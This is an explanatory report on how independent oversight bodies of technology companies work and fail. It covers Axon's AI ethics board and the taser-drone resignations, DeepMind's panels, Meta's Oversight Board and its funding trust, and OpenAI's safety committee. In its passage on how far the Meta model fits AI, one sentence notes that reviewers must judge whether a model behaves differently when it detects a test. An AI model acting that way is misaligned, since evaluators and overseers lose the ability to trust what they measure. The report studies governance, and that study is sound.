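Axon sells tasers, body-worn cameras and online storage for police evidence, and about 94% of US police agencies issue its tasers to their officers. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board to advise on new products, "not to formally approve" them, according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019).

This board also began with a dispute over its membership. Axon invited campaigners for civil liberties and racial justice, but most of them declined, some because they would have had to sign non-disclosure agreements. An open letter criticised the board's composition and working rules. The board attached the letter to its first report, conceded that its membership was not diverse enough, and added people its first members had suggested. It survived the kind of dispute that ended Google's council, partly because it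 accepted that its critics had a point.

The members drew up operating principles that committed Axon to, among other things, involving the board at the earliest stage of a new product. By June 2019 they judged that Axon had been "fastidious" in keeping these commitments. At first, Axon disclosed so much that it took up a great deal of the board's time. The non-disclosure agreements covered products in development. Members could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but had to stay silent about any product Axon dropped.

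The first report covered face recognition, which on a body camera means comparing the faces of people an officer meets with a list of wanted people. The board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for this use. It wanted far greater accuracy, and equal accuracy across races, ethnicities and genders, before anyone deployed it. It also wanted evidence of benefits, open democratic approval in each place that adopted the technology, and limits on how far police could customise it. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products.

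Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* records that Axon agreed. (The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the board's meetings and published its reports.) Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said that "current face matching technology raises serious ethical concerns", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* describes the agreement as a promise not to proceed "given the current state of the technology", so Axon could return to face recognition if the technology improved. The board also expected to reconsider the question when its conditions were met.

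The board had other successes. In October 2019, after Axon announced that it would enter the market for automated licence plate readers, the board called for industry-wide regulation of the technology. Axon later accepted nearly all of the board's advice on Fleet 3, its first in-car camera system with a plate reader, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. The members also took credit for the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media.

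### The taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the board's work on the proposal, which took more than a year. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive, which was using a flying taser instead of a gun against an armed person. A taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers often fire a gun from further away, and a flying taser might save the person's life.

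The board first designed the safest pilot it could. A human would control every weapon, a supervisor would have to unlock it before it could fire, and legislators would have to authorise its use. Axon could disable the drones of any police force that misused them. The board then voted on whether Axon should run even this pilot.

A literature review paid for by Axon found only three studies that could show whether tasers change how much force police use. In Chicago, use of force rose 10% after officers received tasers and gun use did not fall, although the number of incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often when some of them carried tasers, but the more aggressive officers may have volunteered for the training first. The third study, from Las Vegas, was more favourable to tasers, but it took place in a training exercise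 where nobody was in danger. Some members also feared that remote operators would come to see people as figures on a screen.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote and nine days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon was developing taser drones for schools and other public places. The plan included surveillance cameras to stream live video and AI to help detect an attack. The board had not considered this use, had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, and had not yet explained its vote to the company. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, objected before the announcement. "I begged Rick not to go public with the weaponized drone plan," he said in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), adding that the operating principles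 required Axon to consult the board first.

Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They objected to the surveillance, to a product they thought could not stop mass shootings, and to Axon's failure to consult them. They had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had voted for it, and Axon's disregard of the vote cannot fully explain the resignations. The breach of the agreed procedure and the new plan for schools also mattered.

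Axon paused the project as the members were leaving. Smith called the drone "an idea, not a product", according to Police Magazine. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported his complaint that the members had left before Axon had heard or addressed their technical questions. Friedman replied that Axon could not have delivered anything for a couple of years, so there had been no reason to rush.

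Smith made a more interesting argument against giving such a board binding powers in *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us*. The former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone. If the board could govern the company, he wrote, Axon would have to appoint more members with "pro-public safety views", and this "would undermine the very reason for having this advisory board". He is probably right that companies would appoint critics only if they were free to ignore them. But the members had accepted that Axon could ignore their advice as long as it listened first, and in June 2022 it acted without doing so.

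### What Axon did next

The board disbanded soon after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, which advises on a limited number of products each year. A year later The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that the council's reports and operating principles were not on Axon's website. Axon had also removed the old board's reports from the site. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes non-violence, asked other investors to vote to end the drone project and complained that Smith had not committed to heeding the new council.

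Axon remained interested in the idea after the pause. In April 2023 the company wrote that it saw opportunities to fit robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots for police and military use. In September it told The Markup that it was still exploring taser drones but had none for sale.

Axon returned to face recognition on 2 December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon body cameras. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a limited trial to find out whether the technology works and is practical. The cameras of about 50 officers compared faces with a list of 6,341 people police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and a list of 724 people wanted on serious warrants. The officers did not see the matches, which trained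 staff reviewed later.

In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) argued that the technology had become "significantly more accurate" and that rules for overseeing it were clearer. He said Axon would tune the system to avoid identifying the wrong person, even if that meant missing some people on the list, and that a human would check every match. He wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" its new council but did not say what the council had advised.

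The old board's conditions offer a way to judge this. Smith's post gave no error rates, overall or by race. In *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story carried by the Daily Herald, Axon said that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Friedman asked the company to publish its evaluations. On democratic approval, the civilian commission that oversees Edmonton's police reviewed the plan in September 2025 and did not object, but Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement. Her office warned that it had not approved the trial, and the police answered that they did not need its approval.

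According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, a fault stopped the matching for a week, and the police were expected to report on the trial before going further. Axon (2026) did not list face recognition among the features of its next body camera when it announced the camera in October 2026, though the camera has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The announcement again called the new council "independent".

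Axon kept its 2019 promise for six years, which is a long time for voluntary restraint in a competitive market. A panel of outsiders was supposed to help decide when the technology was good enough to test, but by 2025 that panel no longer existed. Axon made the judgement itself and has not published the evidence for it, though it may be right.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Much less is known about the ethics board linked to Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. The two companies did not mention the board when they announced the deal, and the public learned of it from a leak to The Information, a technology news site. The Guardian reported in January 2017 that senior DeepMind staff had since confirmed the board existed. The newspaper had asked both companies several times who was on it and what it did, but DeepMind had refused to say, or even to confirm that the board had met.

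The rest of what is known about DeepMind's ethics board comes from anonymous sources. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, Hodson reported that the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before Google bought DeepMind. A person familiar with the deal told him that it gave an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (a system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do) that DeepMind developed. Another source said that DeepMind's three founders all sat on the board. DeepMind did not answer his detailed questions, and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

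If both sources were right, the board had more formal legal power than any panel described so far. But it was not independent, because the founders would have been overseeing their own company's work. Its purpose would have been to protect DeepMind's control of its technology against Google, which may or may not have served the public. No published record shows that the board ever made a decision, and neither company appears to have announced its end.

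### The causes compared

The table shows what the evidence supports for each body. "Documented" means the company or the members stated the cause publicly. "Reported" means the cause comes from journalists' accounts.

| Body | Disputed membership | Reorganisation | Advice overridden | Quarrel over access or consultation | Money withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's panel | No evidence | Documented | Reported doubts about its influence | Reported | No evidence |
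| Google's council | Strong evidence, but Google did not say so | No evidence | It had given no advice | No evidence | No evidence |
| Axon's board | Disputed in 2018, but survived | No evidence | Documented | Documented: no consultation on schools | No evidence |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Hodson's article links the complaint about the DeepMind Health panel's weak powers to a named member, though only second-hand. Several people told Hodson that Mike Bracken resigned from the panel in December 2017 because he thought it was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. Bracken had reportedly asked Mustafa Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert argued that members' freedom to speak openly made for "more radical governance" than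 Bracken had expected.

Twitter's advisory council, which Elon Musk dissolved after buying the company, only loosely fits the causes in the table. The closest is reorganisation, since a new owner ended what earlier managers had set up. Technology companies often change owners and chief executives, so any panel that depends on one sponsor inside the company risks the same outcome.

None of these bodies ended because its company cut off its funding. A company that can close a panel with an announcement doesn't need to cut its funding first. Funding becomes the main vulnerability when the company has given up the power to close the panel directly. The closest example is Meta's dispute with its Oversight Board over funding, which the board survived.

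The remedies also differ. A better way of choosing members might have saved Google's council, but it would not have helped DeepMind Health's panel, whose membership nobody inside the company disputed. That panel needed a promise that bound whoever took over the unit. At Axon, the operating principles served as a promise, but there was no penalty for breaking them.

### What a closure proves

The known cases give little direct support to the common view among critics that companies close panels to punish them for saying something unwelcome. Google closed its council before the members had criticised anything. The reorganisation is enough to explain why DeepMind Health's panel ended when it did. The panel members who criticised Axon left voluntarily.

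That does not clear the companies. A company that did close a panel for its criticism would probably give another explanation, and reorganisations are frequent enough to provide one. The power to close a panel can also affect its work without being used, because members who know that a harsh report might be their last may soften it. The panel then survives because it has become harmless, so a long-lived panel may deserve more suspicion than one that ended in a dispute.

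A company can also have good reasons to close a panel. Google's council had no agreed agenda, no stated rights and a membership that many employees rejected. Four meetings a year would not have fixed these problems. Keeping the council for appearances would have been closer to ethics washing than closing it was.

The company's next step helps to separate these explanations. A company that still wants scrutiny but dislikes the panel's design will replace it with a better one that is at least as independent. Google does not appear to have announced a comparable external council since 2019. Axon did replace its board, but an executive led the new body, and it published less. The old board had published its disagreements with Axon and its own shortcomings. On this evidence, the replacement was worse, however good its private advice may be.

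### Resignation as a sanction

Members of an advisory panel can't stop a product, fine a company or make it answer them, but they can leave and say why. For Axon's board this worked in the short term. The company paused the drone, the press covered the story widely, and an investor took up the issue. In January 2023, the former members published the report on the project, based on their year of research.

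Several conditions made the resignations effective. Nine people left on the same day with a joint statement, so Axon couldn't dismiss it as one person's grievance. They were well-known lawyers, researchers and campaigners whose reputations had given the board its credibility. They could also explain publicly why they left, partly by luck. Their non-disclosure agreements covered products in development but allowed comment on anything Axon had made public, and Smith had just announced the drone. If Axon had broken its earlier agreement to a public report on the board's decision and built the drone quietly, members who resigned could have said very little about why.

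Bracken's departure from DeepMind Health's panel had none of these advantages. He left alone, and the panel continued without him. A public account of his reasons came more than a year later, after DeepMind had announced the panel's end.

Members can resign only once, and they lose access and influence when they do. Those who left the Axon board lost what they called an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were planning, along with the chance to comment on Axon's next products, including the return of face recognition. Friedman could criticise the Edmonton trial only as an outsider, from what Axon had chosen to publish. The members most willing to object are also the first to leave, and the company can then choose successors who are less likely to object.

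This makes the threat of resignation more useful than the act, if managers believe it. Before June 2022, Axon had reason to keep the panel's members content, and it accepted much of their advice. The threat failed when Smith either did not expect them to leave or thought the announcement mattered more than keeping them. Staying can be the better choice for a member who still has influence. But members who stay after the company has broken its promise to consult them lend their names to decisions they did not expect, and the nine had good reason to think they had reached that point.

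### The endings and successes that nobody sees

Three or four panels are too few to show how often panels fail, and they are not a fair sample. Companies publicize their new panels, so a collapse makes news, while successes usually get less attention. For example, Axon changed its plate reader on the board's advice, but few people outside policing will have heard about it because the board described the change in an end-of-year report.

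Axon's confidentiality rules made the problem worse. If the board persuaded the company to abandon a product before launch, its members could not disclose this, so the public would not have learned of the board's most complete successes. The members could mention the social media tool in their resignation statement, but there may have been other such products that they could not mention. Anyone who judges the board by its public record will therefore underrate it, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

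Neglect is just as hard to see. When a panel stops meeting, or its members no longer receive anything important to read, there is no resignation letter to reveal it. DeepMind's ethics board may have worked hard in private or never done anything, and Axon's current council may be giving blunt advice that the company follows. The panels that left enough evidence to study were mostly those with outspoken members and the freedom to publish, which also made their failures public.

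## What has Meta's Oversight Board achieved with binding powers?

DeepMind Health's panel, Google's council and Axon's ethics board could only advise. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and it has issued more than 200 binding decisions since January 2021. Its record is the best available evidence of what binding power achieves, because no other independent review panel has held such power over a large technology company for as long. But the board judges social media posts and has no say in how Meta builds AI models.

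### From a post to a ruling

A user who thinks Meta was wrong to remove a post, or to leave someone else's up, can appeal to the board only after going through Meta's own appeals process. Meta can also refer cases itself, usually ones it finds difficult. The board receives millions of requests and takes a tiny fraction of them, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists the board's selection criteria, such as whether a case could affect many users or raise important questions about Meta's policies.

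A five-member panel, including at least one member from the region concerned, examines each full case. Meta explains its decision and answers questions, the user can submit a statement, and anyone can send comments. In the podcast discussion *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer on the board, compares the work to a court's review of legislation. The panel asks whether Meta applied its own published rules correctly, then whether those rules respect international human rights law. A rule might fail the second test if it gives users too little notice or punishes them disproportionately. The panel sends its draft to the whole board, and a majority can order a new review. A standard case can take up to 90 days, but the board can decide urgent ones within days.

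Once the board rules on a post, Meta has seven days to restore or remove it, unless doing so would break the law. Meta has also promised to treat identical posts in the same context the same way where technically feasible. The board has no other binding powers, so it can't order Meta to rewrite a rule, change how it ranks posts or hire more moderators.

The board can also recommend changes. Meta must reply publicly to each recommendation within 60 days, but it may refuse. Meta can also ask the board for a policy advisory opinion on a general question, and it may reject that advice too. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The board says Meta has adopted about 75% of its recommendations at least in part.

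Board members have more protection than members of the other panels. They serve three-year terms, and the trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide cases. In July 2026 the board had 20 members, half the number that Facebook (now Meta) originally planned.

### When obeying was costly

Many of the rulings required little of Meta. Yoshino admits that a lot of them corrected "knuckleheaded" mistakes that any careful employee would have fixed. In one case, Meta's moderators had missed a picture of curtains whose caption, read together with the image, urged transgender people to kill themselves. Meta took the post down and had no reason to object.

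A harder test was a video on the Facebook page of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, in which he threatened his political opponents with beatings. Meta had left it up because it considered the video newsworthy. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove it. Yoshino recalls that the members waited anxiously, because Hun Sen might have expelled Facebook or shut down the country's internet. Meta removed the video, and the Cambodian government barred the board's members from the country.

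Meta followed the board's binding order but refused its non-binding recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months, which would have done more to restrain him. The case is good evidence that Meta keeps its promise to follow binding rulings when doing so is awkward. However, Cambodia is a small market, and no ruling has yet threatened a large part of Meta's revenue.

### The Biden video

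The board influenced Meta's rules more through a case in which it upheld the company's decision. In 2022, President Joe Biden placed an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest and kissed her on the cheek. Someone edited footage of this into a loop in which he seemed to touch her chest repeatedly, and a Facebook user posted it in May 2023 with a caption calling him a paedophile. Meta left the post up because its rule on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said. The loop had been edited without AI, and it misrepresented Biden's actions rather than his words.

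In February 2024 the board agreed that the post did not break the rule. But it thought the rule made little sense, since a false video of an action can mislead people as badly as false speech, whatever software produced it. It recommended that Meta extend the rule to audio and actions, and label, rather than remove, misleading content that broke no other rule. In April 2024 Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-made video, audio and images, and would stop removing posts solely because they broke the old rule.

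Yoshino says that Meta was "shockingly" not labelling manipulated media until the board pointed this out. That gives the board slightly too much credit, because Meta announced labels for AI-generated images the day after the ruling, as part of work with other companies that must have begun earlier. The board probably persuaded Meta to widen the policy and to use labels instead of removal, which still affected far more people than a decision about one video could.

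When Meta interviewed Yoshino, he kept asking whether the board's rulings were binding, because he did not want to be a "heat shield" for the company. Having served on the board, he thinks its recommendations have had more effect overall than its rulings, because a recommendation can deal with the cause of a mistake, such as poor training of moderators, while a ruling corrects one instance of it.

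The board's binding power may still make Meta more likely to follow its recommendations. Meta has to take part in each case, the public can read the board's reasons, and the board can return to a problem in later cases. But Axon accepted nearly all of its ethics board's advice on a licence plate reader, even though that board had no binding power. The two examples suggest that much of the benefit comes from a duty to listen and reply, as long as the company wants to keep working with the board.

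Some of the board's results are modest but measurable. After the board advised it to, Meta gave users more specific notices when it removed their posts because a government had reported the content under local law. Turner reports that over one year the share of affected users who received a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the board's creation from inside Facebook, says in the same podcast that senior managers who once tried to kill the project now value it, and that the policy team likes having outsiders do "incredibly hard thinking" for it. Her account is second-hand and hard to interpret, since managers might like a panel because it is useful or because it causes them little trouble.

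### What Meta did not tell the board

The board depends on Meta for information. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven. Some of those seven were about whether Facebook's design had made Trump's posts more visible, an issue arguably more important than the posts themselves.

In the same case the board asked about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before moderators could remove them. Facebook replied that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. That September the Wall Street Journal revealed from leaked documents that cross-check had covered 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook asked the board to review the programme later that month, and in October the board agreed and publicly criticised the company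 for not being fully forthcoming. The board's opinion of December 2022 made 32 recommendations and described in detail how Meta had protected users who mattered to its business. Without the leak, the board might have gone on believing Facebook's original answer.

### January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. Meta would also search less actively for posts that broke its rules, and it loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Zuckerberg argued that earlier moderation had led to "too much censorship", according to *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (Rooprai, 2026). Engadget writes that he reportedly led the changes himself after meeting then President-elect Trump. Meta has sometimes asked the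 board for advice on major policy changes, but it did not do so for these.

The charter gives the board authority over decisions about posts and a right to a reply when it makes a recommendation, but it does not oblige Meta to consult the board before changing the rules that the board applies. In April 2025 the board rebuked Meta for acting "hastily". It could still order Meta to remove a post that the new, looser rules allowed if human rights law required it, but it could not restore the old rules or the fact-checkers.

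Later that year Meta did ask the board for advice on extending Community Notes to other countries, and in March 2026 the board warned of risks to human rights. The request gave the board a real chance to influence the details of the expansion, but Meta made it only after replacing fact-checking in the United States.

When Axon bypassed its ethics board, nine members resigned within days. The members of Meta's board did not leave as a group. They had more to give up, because they could still make binding decisions on individual posts and expect Meta to respond publicly to their criticism. They were also well paid. That influence alone makes their decision to stay defensible, but outsiders cannot tell how much the pay mattered to them.

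Meta made another large change in March 2026, when it said it would rely more on advanced AI models to moderate posts. The board's co-chairs responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They saw possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, and urged Meta to publish its test results. They also wrote that the board "stands ready" to assess the systems, but the board has no right to inspect them.

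### The money

Meta pays for the board through a trust. The table shows what it has paid or promised.

| Date | Meta's payment or promise |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million, to set up the trust |
| 2022 | A further $150 million |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years |
| Early 2026 | Reduced funding, with more cuts signalled for 2027 and 2028 |
| May 2026 | An additional $13 million, to keep the board running through 2028 |

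Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* made the cuts public. Its sources said that Meta had told board members it might stop paying after 2028, that staff expected another round of layoffs, and that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions. The cuts may not have broken the 2024 commitment, since Meta may have been paying well above the minimum. In April 2026, Engadget reported that Meta had paid only half of the 2028 instalment, already one of the smaller ones, while Meta and the board discussed the board's future.

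On 28 May the board announced the extra funding, which Reuters put at $13 million. That would cover about five months at $30 million a year. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, board co-chair Paolo Carozza says that Meta also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases, ask for policy advice and respond to recommendations. His announcement does not mention any money for 2029 or later.

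Platformer attributes the cuts to Meta's wish to save money for AI data centres and its replacement of human moderators with automated systems. But $30 million is less than 0.02% of Meta's 2024 revenue of roughly $165 billion, so a change of priorities is more plausible. Facebook set up the board when its reputation was in crisis, and Nick Clegg, the executive who had championed it most, left in 2025. The cuts came within about a year of the board's rebuke of April 2025, but no published evidence shows that Meta made them as punishment.

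### What the irrevocable trust protects

Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) said the company had created the trust so that the board could "safeguard its ability to make independent decisions". The trust is a Delaware non-charitable purpose trust. Most trusts hold money for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust holds money for a stated aim, in this case to fund, manage and oversee the board. Business Law Today (2019) explains that Delaware law lets the founder of such a trust alter, and in some cases remove, the trustees' legal duties. The protection such a trust gives therefore depends on how its founder drafts it.

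Meta cannot reclaim the money it has paid in, so the board could criticise the company in April 2025 without risking the funds it already held. Staff and members can also count on that money when they take on a case that will last for months. DeepMind Health's panel and Google's council had no comparable protection for their funding.

The trust does not protect money that Meta has yet to pay. Meta can reduce later contributions, pay in instalments or let the fund run out without violating the trust's terms. An endowment would be safer, but to provide $30 million a year indefinitely from investment returns of 4% above inflation, it would need $750 million, more than two and a half times what Meta contributed in 2019 and 2022 together. Meta chose to pay for a few years at a time, which is cheaper and keeps the board dependent on Meta's next funding decision.

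Meta also has some control over the board's legal documents. Under the March 2020 version of the trust agreement (Facebook, 2020), the trustees could amend the agreement only with the consent of the company and of the bank that serves as corporate trustee. The agreement has changed since, most recently in December 2025, but Engadget reports that Meta must still approve changes to the board's governing documents. The trust agreement overrides the charter if the two conflict, according to the board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025).

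This arrangement stops the trustees from rewriting the board's purpose, but it also stops the board from finding other clients. In autumn 2025 the board asked Meta to approve changes that would let it work for AI companies, and by April 2026 Meta had not said whether it would. Some AI companies had privately shown interest, according to Engadget's source. Meta had a legitimate worry, because board members who had received years of confidential briefings about its systems would be advising its competitors. However, Meta has long encouraged the board to seek other funders, and the board needs Meta's consent to serve them.

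A trust can guarantee money for a panel's salaries and offices, but it can't make a company consult the panel or send it important cases, so no trust could have prevented what happened in January 2025. If Meta stopped referring cases, the board could still hear users' appeals, but these tend to concern single posts.

### The proposals for AI companies

Members of the board spent much of 2026 arguing that AI companies should copy it. In July, Yoshino and Lemos called for bodies that make specific decisions and publish reasoned opinions on whether a company is living up to its stated values. They want such a body to have the secure funding, protected terms and public replies described earlier. They also want it to control its own membership, draw members from around the world and separate binding decisions clearly from advice. It would apply standards that the company cannot change for convenience,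 such as international human rights law or a document the company has committed to in advance.

Nossel, another member, followed in September with an essay that drew on her experience at Meta to discuss what effective oversight of AI would require. Earlier in the year she had argued that the "constitution" Anthropic published for its Claude models needed an outside body to enforce it. On 1 October the Oversight Board addressed AI developers in its open letter.

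All of these writers have a stake in the idea. Their only funder may leave after 2028, and AI companies are the most obvious replacement. *What We're Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026) lists more work on AI and contact with more companies among the board's plans for the year. The members are open about their positions, and Yoshino is frank about the board's faults. He says that if the board were starting today, many companies should fund it from the beginning. But people who want to extend the board's model to AI companies have little reason to discuss where it would fit badly.

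There would also be new conflicts of interest if the board could delay the release of a model. Stephen Neal, who chairs the trust, is a director of Nvidia, which sells chips to Meta and most of its AI rivals. His directorship matters little in a dispute about a Facebook post.

Yoshino responds to the criticism that an independent oversight body would help companies avoid regulation. He says he has seen no evidence that Meta's board slowed the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The EU adopted the law in 2022, after the board had begun work, which supports his view. But one law in one jurisdiction can't show that such a body wouldn't influence legislators elsewhere.

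### How far the model fits AI

An AI company that copied the board exactly would give outsiders the final say on individual chatbot answers. They could rule on whether a model should have refused a request, while the company kept control of training, testing and release. Such rulings could be worthwhile. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) assesses how well AI models protect free expression, and the board prompted ten models for the study, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The work suited the members' expertise and needed no special access, because anyone can prompt a chatbot.

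The most serious decisions about AI are more technical. Reviewers need specialist skills and access to versions of a model that the public never sees to judge whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Kevin Frazier, the podcast's host, doubts that any body would easily find the knowledge, time and resources for questions on this scale. The board's members are mainly experts in free speech and human rights. They could commission technical work, as DeepMind Health's panel did when it hired security testers, but they would need to know what to ask for.

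The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) starts from this problem. It asks each company to admit several outside organisations, each with deep technical expertise in its area of risk. The evaluators would have full editorial control and would accept no payment that depends on their findings. A company could have both these evaluators and a board, with the evaluators establishing what a model can do and the board deciding what the company must do about it.

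Secrecy is a further obstacle. A disputed post is usually public, and the board can describe it in its decision so that readers can judge the reasoning. But an AI company treats tests of an unreleased model as trade secrets, and publishing the details of a weakness could help attackers. A panel might therefore have to omit the deciding evidence from its published opinion. The cross-check affair also shows the danger of relying on a company's answers. Reviewers of an AI company would need to read internal documents and run their own tests, which the board has no right to do at Meta.

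Timing may be the hardest difference for an AI panel to overcome. The board usually acts after Meta has made its decision. That is tolerable for posts because Meta can restore one it wrongly removed, though the user may have lost an audience in the meantime. A company that releases a model's weights for download cannot recall them, so an AI panel would have to rule before release, and someone would have to decide what happens if it has not finished. If the company may go ahead anyway, managers can defeat the panel by sending it the evidence late. Requiring the company to wait would let a slow panel hold up a product for months, and few companies would agree to that while their rivals kept releasing models.

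Human rights law gives detailed guidance on restricting speech because courts and UN bodies have worked on that problem for decades. It gives much less help in deciding how small the chance of a catastrophe must be before a company may release a model. Klonick notes that AI governance is more concerned with the safety of humanity than with a user's right to speak. Yoshino replies that rights and structures depend on each other, and that ethics without law is too subjective. That is a fair argument for a legal standard, but it does not establish how much risk is acceptable.

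A company's own safety policy might supply the rules for a panel to apply, and Yoshino and Lemos accept such documents if the company has committed to them beforehand. Their example is Meta's community standards, which Meta loosened in January 2025 without consulting the board. An AI company could weaken its safety policy in the same way, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and a panel with the Oversight Board's powers could only apply the new version and object. To address this, a company would have to give the panel a vote on policy changes, or at least agree to a delay and a public hearing before any change took effect, neither of which Meta has ever given its board.

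The duty to reply, the publication of reasons, and protected terms for members are the parts of the Oversight Board's design that AI companies could adopt most easily. They cost little and do not require the panel to understand an AI model better than its developers do. Sixty days is too long to wait for a reply if a model will be on sale within a month, so an AI company would have to reply before release.

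Companies have so far had little reason to accept even this much. People at TikTok, YouTube and other platforms that had considered their own boards told Klonick that their reputations were not suffering as Meta's had. Yoshino approached other companies and got "one door slammed in our face after another". Some worried about their confidential information or did not want to give a competitor credit. Others told him they liked the board's opinions and could read them for free. By July 2026 no AI company had publicly shown interest in working with the board, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Yoshino expects this to change only after an AI crisis comparable to those that led Facebook to create the board.

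## Can the oversight bodies of OpenAI and Anthropic overrule management?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, at least on paper, stop the company from releasing an AI model, a power Meta's Oversight Board does not have over Meta. The committee's chair has testified that it twice asked for a release to be delayed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, who have direct power over releases, but it has no such power itself. Neither the committee nor the trust publishes its decisions, so outsiders have to work out what they do from legal agreements, court testimony and incidents.

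### A dismissal that failed

OpenAI's nonprofit has controlled its for-profit business since creating it in 2019. The nonprofit's board was supposed to keep the business to its mission of developing artificial general intelligence that benefits everyone. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to TIME, employees and investors revolted, and Altman soon returned. Three directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, then left the board.

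The directors had used the strongest legal power a board has over management and still lost, because the employees and investors the company needed sided with Altman. Toner and McCauley later wrote that without outside oversight this kind of self-regulation would be "unenforceable". Every formal power described below could fail for the same reason.

The committee came out of the next crisis, in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control if it became more capable than people. Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. OpenAI broke up the team and announced the new committee less than ten days later (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*).

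OpenAI (2024) gave the committee 90 days to review its safeguards. Four directors led it, including Altman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, and five senior employees were also members. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to review the safety of a company he ran, and would then consider the committee's recommendations as a director. OpenAI still listed him as a member when Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, joined that August.

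In September 2024 OpenAI published the committee's recommendations, the first of which was independent governance for safety. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee, and Kolter became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment. None of the four worked for OpenAI, so the committee was independent of the chief executive, but its members were not outsiders, since all were OpenAI directors.

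### The power to halt a release

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because the nonprofit held charitable assets, and they used this leverage to obtain written commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's powers in the most detail.

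Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The company also had to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. In deciding such matters, committee members and company directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings.

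The nonprofit's board had already granted most of this authority by written consent on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced Altman's departure from the committee. The agreements mainly changed who could object if the board took that authority away. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum unless California agrees in writing, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. That makes the promise harder to break than any that Google or Axon made to its panel.

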